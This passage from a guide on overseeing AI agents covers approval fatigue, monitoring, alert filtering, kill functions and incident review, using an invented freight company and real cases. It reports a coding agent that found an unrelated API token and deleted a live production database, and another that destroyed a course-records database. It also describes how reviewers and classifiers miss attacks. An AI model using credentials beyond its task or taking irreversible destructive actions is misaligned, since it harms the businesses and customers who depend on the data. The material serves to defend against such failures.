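The company then needs a way to pick the 2,000 actions. The best criteria are facts that software can read, such as the amount, the age of the carrier's bank details and whether a matching booking exists. The model's stated confidence is a poor criterion, since Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models. The other 18,000 actions go ahead within the software's limits, with automatic checks and sampled review.

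### How well people check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, although its strength varies with the task and software design. People can also develop approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

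Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

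Anthropic also ran the commands through its classifier, a program that evaluates each command automatically, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%). The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the classifier the default in its product. The testers' own code was also not at risk, and people may review commands more carefully when protecting their own systems. In real use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't show whether they review them carefully. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

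People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

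The different tasks probably explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and should have refused more than a third of the requests, while Anthropic's testers had one bad command among dozens of routine ones. The freight company's approvers would be in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers, because nearly all of their requests would be legitimate.

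Attackers make the job harder still. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, and compromised the agents that helped them. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong when they were warned just at the start, compared with 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants. Li and colleagues give two inconsistent sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but at least three-quarters of participants missed the attack with each type of warning.

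Approvers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found the defect when it made an automatic check fail, but when the code passed the checks, they often missed it while feeling highly confident.

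None of these studies tested clerks approving payments for an employer who could train them and check their work, so the officer should test the company's own approvers. One way is to mix 20 false requests into every 2,000, have software block payment on any that are approved, and count how many the approvers refuse. If they refuse only three, the company shouldn't count approval as a control.

### Asking less often and showing more

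Sending approvers fewer requests may be safer as well as cheaper. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 high-consequence actions are wrong, and 14 of those are among the 2,000 ranked riskiest. Approvers who hurry through all 20,000 and catch 15% of the wrong actions would stop three. If they reviewed only the riskiest 2,000, took their time and caught 60%, they would stop about eight. This depends on how well the ranking picks out the wrong actions. A random 2,000 would include only about two of the 20, and careful approvers would stop about one.

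*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who tire and reaches a similar conclusion, that beyond some point, sending them more actions to review makes the outcome worse. The paper didn't test this on people, so a company would have to find that point from its own false requests.

Too many requests can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, approves whatever code that script contains.

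Even a clear description may leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A request to email a price list to a customer looks harmless unless the approver knows that the agent took the address from an unverified message an hour earlier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts also show whether the user could undo the action. A good request from the payment agent would include:

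- the invoice amount next to the price in the booking;
- the date on which the carrier's bank details last changed, and who changed them;
- other payments to the same carrier that week, in case the agent has split an invoice;
- how long the company has to recall the payment.

It can also help to ask for approval earlier, at the planning stage. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with their agents, as well as watching them and reviewing the results. Anthropic's customers reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. For a long repair, an engineer could approve a one-page plan, and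 software could then stop the agent if it touched a system not listed in the plan.

When the right answer is already clear, the company should settle it in a rule. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules before the simulated day, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made a request, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching requests that followed. They blocked 39.6% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed each action. The exact gap is uncertain because Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended.

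An automatic reviewer can check all 20,000 actions without tiring, leaving people to handle the 2,000, but it will make mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over, so the officer should ask a supplier whether the company can add its own rules.

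The approval queue can become a target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. If the payment agent normally sends 100 requests a day and suddenly sends 100 in an hour, the software should pause the agent instead of adding more requests to the queue.

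### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, which the company blamed on an erroneous "software code deployment". According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon executive Treadwell wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. The note also listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the reference to AI disappeared from the note before the meeting it was written for.

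Amazon disputes much of this, stating that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake affect more than it should have. Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

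It was Amazon's second such dispute in three weeks. The Financial Times had reported in February that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, caused an outage at its cloud division in December. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon's reply that the cause was "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls". These accounts don't show whether Amazon ever applied the sign-off rule or what effect it had.

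Even by Amazon's account, the AI tool's bad advice reached the live system through a person who followed it. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but might also have approved a change that looked plausible, as many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who believes people now rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

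Senior sign-off also takes a lot of the most experienced people's time. If the freight company's engineers made 800 AI-assisted changes every four weeks, a 15-minute review of each would take 200 hours. A rule that covered only the changes that could stop bookings might take 20 hours. The company should also limit how far any single change can spread, because that reduces the damage even when the reviewer misses a fault.

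### Supervising agents while they work

A person can closely watch only one or two agents at a time, so companies have to reserve live supervision for unusual work. Even then, the watcher may notice a problem too late. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when he realised that it had begun destroying the live site, including a database with years of course records. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent had misidentified which system was real. Grigorev restored the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

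Software has to monitor most runs and call a person when something looks wrong. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, measured what this monitoring adds to repairs made afterwards. They ran 32 small tasks, such as processing a refund, three times each and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. They checked whether the final result was correct and whether the agent had avoided unsafe steps.

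| Intervention | Correct result | No unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| Repair after the run | 99% | 50% |
| Detection during the run, then repair | 97.9% | 87.5% |

Repairing faults after a run corrected almost every result but didn't make the runs any safer, because correcting an order doesn't undo the earlier change to the wrong order. Detecting faults during the run stopped many of them before they led to a harmful step. The remaining failures were irreversible actions that the agent completed before the next check, so such actions need approval in advance. The detector found all 72 planted faults with no false alarms, but no company should expect its own monitoring to do as well.

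### What to log and what should raise an alert

For every step, the company should log which copy of the agent acted, the model version, the text the model received and produced, the tool call with its details, and the result. If someone approved the action, the log should include that person's name and what the request showed them. A copy of the affected data from before the change lets staff see what the agent altered and often restore it. The model's explanation of each step is also worth keeping, but staff should check it against the logged tool calls because it may be wrong.

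Conventional monitoring checks for crashes, error codes and slow responses, but an agent can fail without producing any of them. Wang, Pei and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks an agent to move a medical appointment but keep the old one until a new time is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment, then finds no free slot. In another example, an expenses agent classes a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Every tool call in both cases succeeds, so the technical record shows no errors.

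At the freight company, the equivalent would be an agent that cancels a truck before another carrier has accepted the load. To catch failures like this, alerts have to cover what the work means as well as whether the software ran:

- A control blocked something, such as a payment to an account not on file.
- A quantity is unusual, such as three times the normal number of deletions in an hour.
- Steps happened in a forbidden order, such as a cancellation before a replacement.
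- Expected work is missing, such as no payments by noon on a working day.
- A second model judges that a charge doesn't fit the booking.

The last kind of alert is the most flexible, but it is also the least reliable because the second model can be wrong too. Software can check for the other kinds with fixed rules.

Each alert also needs a level of urgency. Google's *On-Call* describes a scheme from the note-taking company Evernote. The most urgent events page the engineer on duty, who must be able to act on them immediately. Less urgent ones go to the team by email for the next business day, and the rest only appear on dashboards. For the freight company, a possible payment to the wrong carrier would justify a page at 3 a.m., while a badly worded email draft could wait until morning.

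### Silent failures in a working system

*When Errors Become Narratives* covers 22 incidents in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, and its operator had 4,286 tests and 827 automatic checks. The tests and checks showed no problem during most of the incidents, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70% of the incidents were discovered because a person read the system's output and thought something looked wrong.

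In one incident, a malformed character caused an error, and a script stored the error messages where the model expected news. The model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the operator received it as a routine digest. At the freight company, an agent that writes the daily cash forecast could similarly turn the error from a failed database query into a forecast that looks normal.

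In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive were failing. The operator's diagnostic tools lacked permission to examine the drive and returned nothing, which the operator read as normal.

A similarly small mistake caused the 67 checks to run on empty text for months. The checking software read each check's code from one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The software ran nothing, and because nothing failed, it recorded a pass each time. The operator discovered this only after planting a violation that a new check should have caught and seeing no alarm.

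The operator also reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them, while checks added afterwards would largely prevent 13 from recurring. Automatic checks were good at preventing repeats, but it mostly took a human reader to find new kinds of failure. The operator began spending half an hour a week reading the output as a user would.

The incidents came from one system, whose unusually attentive operator classified them with the help of an AI model. The 22 incidents exclude anything the tests caught before it became a silent failure, which makes the tests look worse than they were. The 70% figure therefore can't be used to predict results at another company. The planted violation is stronger evidence because it directly showed that an alarm did not work.

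The freight company can test its own alarms in the same way. Once a month, someone switches off the connection to the bank, enters a fake invoice payable to an unlisted account, and waits for the duty phone to ring. This tests every step between the log and the phone. Each check should also report how many records it examined, since a check that examined 286 payments yesterday and none today has probably broken.

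Alarms should not depend on the system they monitor. If the freight company's mail system fails, a warning sent by email won't reach anyone. During a nine-hour outage in the study, three separate alarms failed, one of them because a quiet-hours filter had silenced even the emergency channel.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose ten of the freight company's 1,000,000 actions in four weeks are harmful. Its monitoring detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The monitoring will produce nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 is real.

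That is 357 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take 834 hours every four weeks, which is full-time work for more than five people. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time, and a tired reviewer may come close to doing that.

| Harmful actions detected | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
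| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

A lower false-alarm rate helps the person reading the alerts far more than better detection, which would barely help even if it were perfect. Suppliers tend to advertise the detection rate, so the officer should also ask for the false-alarm rate. At Gusto, a payroll software company, Anthropic's classifier blocked something in about 10% of coding sessions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but doesn't say how many of the blocks were mistaken.

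### On-call rotas and how far software must cut the alerts

Agents work at night, so somebody has to be available to respond. Site reliability engineers share this duty through a rota. The primary responder takes the alerts, and in many teams a secondary takes any that the primary misses. Google's *Being On-Call* limits engineers to spending a quarter of their time on call. At that limit, a team at a single site needs at least eight engineers to keep two on duty at all times in week-long shifts. Two sites in different time zones can each cover their own daytime, with about six engineers per site.

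Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including analysis and follow-up, so it allows at most two per 12-hour shift. *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that regularly got five per shift. Its engineers had time to contain each problem but not to fix the cause, and some engineers left.

Four weeks contain 56 twelve-hour shifts, so one responder at a time can handle at most 112 incidents, or two per shift. If each of the freight company's 10,009 alerts became an incident, every shift would bring about 179. Software therefore has to filter out about 98.9% of the alerts before they reach a person. If it kept all nine real alerts, about one in 12 of those reaching a person would be real, and the false-alarm rate would be about 0.01%.

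The limit is looser if people can dismiss false alarms quickly. Nine real incidents at six hours each take 54 of the 672 hours in those shifts. If a false alarm took 15 minutes, responders could handle about 2,470 of them in the remaining time, and software would have to remove only 75% of the alerts. But responders would then get about 44 pages per shift, nearly all of them false, and would soon assume the next one was false too. Planning for the stricter limit is therefore safer.

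The company could get close to it in two steps. The first is to page people only about high-consequence actions. If all ten harmful actions are high-consequence, the monitoring would raise about 200 false alarms and nine real ones, or 3.7 per shift. The second is to group alerts that share a cause, as Google recommends. If half of the false alarms were duplicates, the responder would get 1.9 pages per shift.

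That is barely within the limit, and Google wants a typical shift to have no incidents. The company would need better rules or a second automatic check to meet that goal. A second check is most useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the bank's records.

Any filter can also discard a real alert. The company should send its planted faults through the filter and count how many reach the responder. About 9,800 alerts on less serious actions would remain, or 490 per working day. Staff could read a sample of these and look for agents that appear unusually often.

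The response time should depend on how quickly harm builds up. Google's typical targets are five minutes for urgent systems and 30 minutes for others. A faulty payment agent capped at 60 payments an hour, averaging $2,000 each, could send $10,000 in five minutes and $60,000 in 30. A five-minute target means the responder can't travel and must always have a laptop within reach. If the company doesn't want to ask that of anyone at night, it can hold payments until staff arrive in the morning.

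A rota can also have too few incidents. Google warns that engineers who rarely handle incidents lose touch with the system and discover gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. It wants every engineer to be on call at least once or twice a quarter and has teams practise on past incidents. At the freight company, nine real alerts would be spread over 56 shifts, so most shifts would pass without one and responders would have to get much of their experience from planted faults.

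## Stopping agents and handling incidents

When an alert turns out to be real, the person on call has to stop the agent, limit the damage and get the work moving again. Companies already do this for software outages and security breaches, and most of the routine carries over to agents. There is less guidance written specifically for AI. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the work the field still has to do, and frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents came third for cost-effectiveness.

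### The procedure in order

Suppose a carrier phones the invented freight company at 11:20 to report that it was paid $2,000 for a load it never carried. The person on duty starts a ten-step procedure.

1. Confirm. Compare the payment with the booking. This takes two minutes and shows that the money went to the wrong carrier. The reason can wait.
2. Set the severity, which determines how much to stop and whom to wake.
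3. Stop. Issue a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend an agent, a group of agents or the whole fleet.
4. Revoke credentials. Cancel the agent's key to the bank and any other key it could have reached.
5. Halt queued and delegated work. Recall payment orders that the bank has not yet carried out, and suspend tasks the agent has passed to other agents.
6. Preserve the logs. Copy them before anyone repairs or restarts anything, together with the agent's current instructions, settings and permissions.
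7. Restore. Recover the money, correct the records and have clerks pay the waiting invoices by hand.
8. Notify the people and organisations outside the company who need to know.
9. Review what happened and assign the fixes.
10. Decide whether the agent returns to service, after requalification.

Steps 3 to 5 should take minutes. When harm builds up faster than a person can respond, software has to stop the agent automatically.

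The first report often comes from a person, as it does here. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Carriers and customers therefore need a phone number to call, and whoever answers needs a way to reach the person on duty.

The company should record its own decisions as well as the agent's actions. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping approvals, documented safeguards and later design changes with the technical logs. For example, the payment log may show only that the agent chose the wrong carrier, while the change record shows that somebody edited its booking search the evening before. Suppliers hold some of the evidence and may delete it after a few weeks, so the company should ask them on the first day of an incident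 to keep it.

### Severity levels

A risk tier describes what an agent could do, while a severity level describes an event. A low-tier agent can still cause the most severe incident if someone has given it a permission that the register doesn't show. The invented company uses four severity levels.

| Level | Event | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grave harm that may be continuing or spreading, or bookings have stopped | Stop every agent that might share the fault; call the officer at any hour |
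| 2 | Grave harm that has clearly ended, or a likely loss above $10,000 | Stop the agent and any others likely to share the fault; tell the officer within an hour |
| 3 | A breach that staff can correct cheaply | Lower the agent's limits; the owner finds the cause within two working days |
| 4 | A near miss | Log it; the owner investigates on the next working day |

The carrier's phone call starts as a level 1 incident. The known loss is only $2,000, but nobody knows yet whether the agent is still paying the wrong carriers. The level should reflect what could still happen, and the company can downgrade the incident once the facts are clearer.

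For this agent, stopping too early costs very little. The agent makes an average of about 12 payments an hour, worth $24,000 in total. Clerks could make those payments by hand in 24 minutes, for perhaps $20. If a fault affected every payment and the company later recovered half the money, an hour's delay would cost $12,000. Stopping for an hour is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault exceeds about one in 600. The threshold would be different for an agent whose work nobody else can do.

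### Why closing the session may not stop the harm

Closing an agent's session ends the loop that sends text to the model, but several things can continue without it:

- Orders that another system already holds. If 30 payment orders are waiting for the bank's 4 p.m. run, the bank will send $60,000 whether or not the agent is running.
- Triggers. The next invoice to arrive may start a new session.
- Other copies, and other agents to which this one has delegated work.
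- Credentials. A program the agent wrote an hour ago may still be using its key, and some systems accept a temporary key until it expires, even after the company has cancelled the account behind it.
- People's reactions. A customer who has received a promised rate may already be loading a truck.

The responder needs a separate credential for cancelling payment orders. If only the agent's own key can cancel them, revoking that key leaves the 30 orders in place and nobody can cancel them.

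The responder should check that a stop has worked by looking at the bank's records rather than the agent's log. A closed session writes nothing to its log, so the log will show no new activity even if a forgotten copy of the agent is still paying carriers.

### When the stop itself does harm

On February 11, 2026, the cloud host Railway changed its abuse detection system, which then began shutting down legitimate customers' programs. One was the server program of Atuin, which synchronises programmers' command histories between their computers. The program did not restart. According to Atuin (2026), its paging was also misconfigured, so the alarm woke nobody and its operator first learned of the outage from users' messages. Users could still record and search their histories, because Atuin had designed its software to keep working on each computer without the server. Once awake, the operator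 moved the service to another host in about 15 minutes.

Atuin had a safe state and somewhere else to run. A safe state is a condition in which the work can stop without causing further damage. Each agent needs the equivalent of both, along with a way for people to do its work. The table gives the invented company's plans.

| Agent | Danger in an abrupt stop | Safe state | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
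| Email assistant | Customers wait for replies that nobody is writing | New mail goes to a staffed inbox; unsent drafts stay there, marked as unsent | Dispatchers write the replies |
| Carrier-payment agent | The bank has paid, but the company's records show the invoice as unpaid | No new orders; software checks each open invoice against the bank's records | Two clerks make the day's 286 payments, which take about nine and a half hours |
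| Coding agent | A database change is half complete | Ordinary software reverses the change, then write access ends | The engineer on duty makes urgent repairs; other changes wait |

Stopping an agent after it sends a payment order but before the invoice is marked paid can cause the same double payment as a late bank confirmation. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. The company's block on second payments against the same invoice number prevents this only if the software records the number before it sends the order.

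The coding agent may finish a database change when its time limit runs out. But if the company makes an emergency stop because the agent may be deleting the wrong records, it can't rely on the agent to clean up, so other software has to reverse the change.

The company should test these plans by stopping agents at random moments in a copy of its systems. Twenty stops without a double payment would be weak evidence that the plans work, but software can run hundreds of such tests overnight. The clerks also need to practice paying carriers by hand. If they haven't done it for a year, they may no longer have access to the bank.

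The company also needs a plan for restarting the agent. If nobody paid carriers for two days, 572 invoices would be waiting. With the agent capped at 60 payments an hour and 12 new invoices arriving each hour, it would need about 12 hours to catch up. An owner under pressure may want to lift the cap during that time, when the company has the least reason to trust the agent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

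PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database. The founder, Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

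The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into credentials that did not match. It searched for an API token, a key that lets software give commands to another service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, the storage unit holding the live database. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and Crane says it took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS could see were in the same volume and were deleted with it.

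| Step | Control that could have prevented or limited the damage |
|---|---|
| The agent meets mismatched credentials | Software pauses the run after a failed login and asks a person |
| It finds an unrelated token | No production keys in any file the agent can read |
| The token can delete the database | A token that can only manage domains |
| One call deletes the volume | Confirmation through a channel the agent can't use, or a delay before deletion |
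| The visible backups disappear too | A backup under a separate account, with regular test restores |
| PocketOS waits more than 30 hours for an answer about recovery | An emergency contact and recovery time agreed with the host |

No human responder could have acted in time. The whole event lasted nine seconds, while Google's target for urgent pages is five minutes. Even if an alarm had gone off at the start, someone would have had only nine seconds to read it, understand it and cancel the token. A person could have prevented the deletion only if it had required their approval first.

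Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through the older route that the agent used. It has since added the delay there, which would have given PocketOS two days to notice the deletion and undo it.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that Railway's customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database, and the domain work needed a token limited by type of action. Keeping the key out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion in either case, and PocketOS could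 have done that itself. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane's admission: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

Written instructions failed here, as they had at Replit. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive "git" commands. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so the rule as quoted may not have covered a deletion at Railway. The list is also poor evidence of the cause, since a model's explanation of its own actions may be wrong.

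### How long the outage lasted and what came back

Crane wrote that PocketOS had waited 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover the data. By then, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their data. Many reports instead describe a 30-hour outage, and *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) refers to more than 30 hours of downtime. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

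Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups that it keeps at another site, although the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on PocketOS's screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, April 26. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows a post dated April 27, possibly because of a time difference, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Chandler's May 4 article was out of date in describing PocketOS as still relying on the old backup.

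The disruption lasted about two days, but Leib reports that restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in direct contact. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer believed somebody was already working on the ticket. A deployer can prepare for this with little effort by getting the name and number of someone at each critical supplier who can start a recovery, and calling that number once or twice a year to check that it still reaches the right person.

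### A television season lost in Sweden

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on November 22. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited material. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. That afternoon, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claim that an AI agent was responsible as disputed.

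The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown". Its programme director then blamed human error and a backup that had not worked. Landymore (2026) noted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this explanation did not quite rule out AI. On October 19, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error with no AI involved. TV4 is not a neutral investigator, but its finding is better evidence than anonymous sources on the first day, so the case should not count as an agent failure.

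Like PocketOS, Mastiff didn't find out that a backup was useless until it needed it, and then had to rebuild from raw material. Mastiff could recut the season from the original footage, but the premiere moved to 2027. A working backup would have saved the season no matter who deleted it.

The case also shows why an incident record should list the event separately from its suspected cause. A company that believed the first report and suspended every agent with access to its files would have lost those agents' work without fixing the backup.

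### What automated trading learned from Knight Capital

Long before AI agents arrived, trading firms had to deal with harmful software that acted faster than its supervisors could. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of American share trading, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

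Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but not the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received.

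Knight missed several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while trading continued. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too.

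The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a $2 million limit that blocked further orders would have taken effect in less than a second. The limit was only displayed on a screen, so it depended on somebody noticing the breach and knowing what to do.

American law already required such blocks. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010 (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010), and most of it applied from July 2011. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, but Knight later paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under it, according to the SEC (2013). The department had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order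 software malfunctioned. A safety officer who accepts a list of controls from an agent's owner could make the same mistake.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) goes further by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) sets out the American requirements. The table adapts rules from both to the invented company.

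| Trading rule | Equivalent for the freight company |
|---|---|
| US: block orders that would exceed a pre-set total | Software refuses payments once all agents together reach a daily limit |
| US: the broker has direct and exclusive control of the limits | Neither an agent nor its supplier can change them |
| EU: after a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated person re-enables it | The payment agent stops after 60 payments in an hour and does not restart by itself |
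| EU: cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Recall every payment order still waiting at the bank |
| EU: real-time alerts within five seconds | The duty phone rings when the software blocks a payment to an unlisted account |
| EU: shut down without disorderly trading, and test the arrangements every year | Each agent has a tested safe state |

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a kill function to be a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. That suits a company whose agents run on several suppliers' systems. Suspending 300 credentials one by one, at 20 seconds each, would take the person on duty 100 minutes. A prepared script could suspend them all at once, or only those of the forty agents on one model. The European rule also requires firms to know which algorithm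 sent each order. Similarly, a freight company can't stop a subset of its agents unless every action is labelled with the agent's name.

The comparison with trading has limits. Orders to buy shares have a price and a quantity and pass through a few known gateways, so software can add them up and block them. The freight company can do the same for payments and deletions, but it can't set a numerical limit on how misleading an email may be. A kill function also stops only actions that haven't happened yet. It could have prevented Knight's later trades, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

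The rules also do not guarantee good practice. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors on areas where their approaches had diverged, including pre-trade controls and testing.

### Reviewing an incident without blame

In a blameless review, the reviewer looks for the conditions that allowed a failure and assumes that people did what seemed reasonable with the information they had. The reviewer builds a timeline from the logs, asks at each step which control was missing or failed, and assigns every fix to a named person with a date. Fixes should be specific, as they were in an incident review by the UK's Ministry of Justice. Staff found that an administrator password was missing from the team's shared store and added it. They also compared the two and a half hours it took to restore the service with their target, and identified changes that might cut that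 time to two hours.

The review should also check for the same weakness elsewhere. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that desk's system and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC found that Knight had limited its responses to preventing "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

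Blaming the agent would be just as narrow. If a review of PocketOS had concluded that the model guessed wrongly, the only remedies would have been a better model or a stricter prompt. Alexey Grigorev took a better approach after Claude Code destroyed the database of course records. Chandler reports that Grigorev added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent itself.

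Critics of blameless review object that nobody is held responsible for the failure. If every error has a systemic explanation, an owner who ignored three warnings gets the same treatment as one who acted on the first. The carrier that went unpaid may also feel that the company has excused itself. AI makes this worse because managers can attribute a decision to the agent as well as to the system.

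The usual reply is that finding the cause and holding people responsible are separate tasks. As with near misses, staff will report their mistakes honestly only if they don't suffer for it. People are then held accountable for duties that everyone knew beforehand. The agent's owner is responsible for its results and for completing the fixes on time, and the company compensates the people the agent harmed. The company can still discipline someone who conceals an incident or knowingly bypasses a control, but through a separate process.

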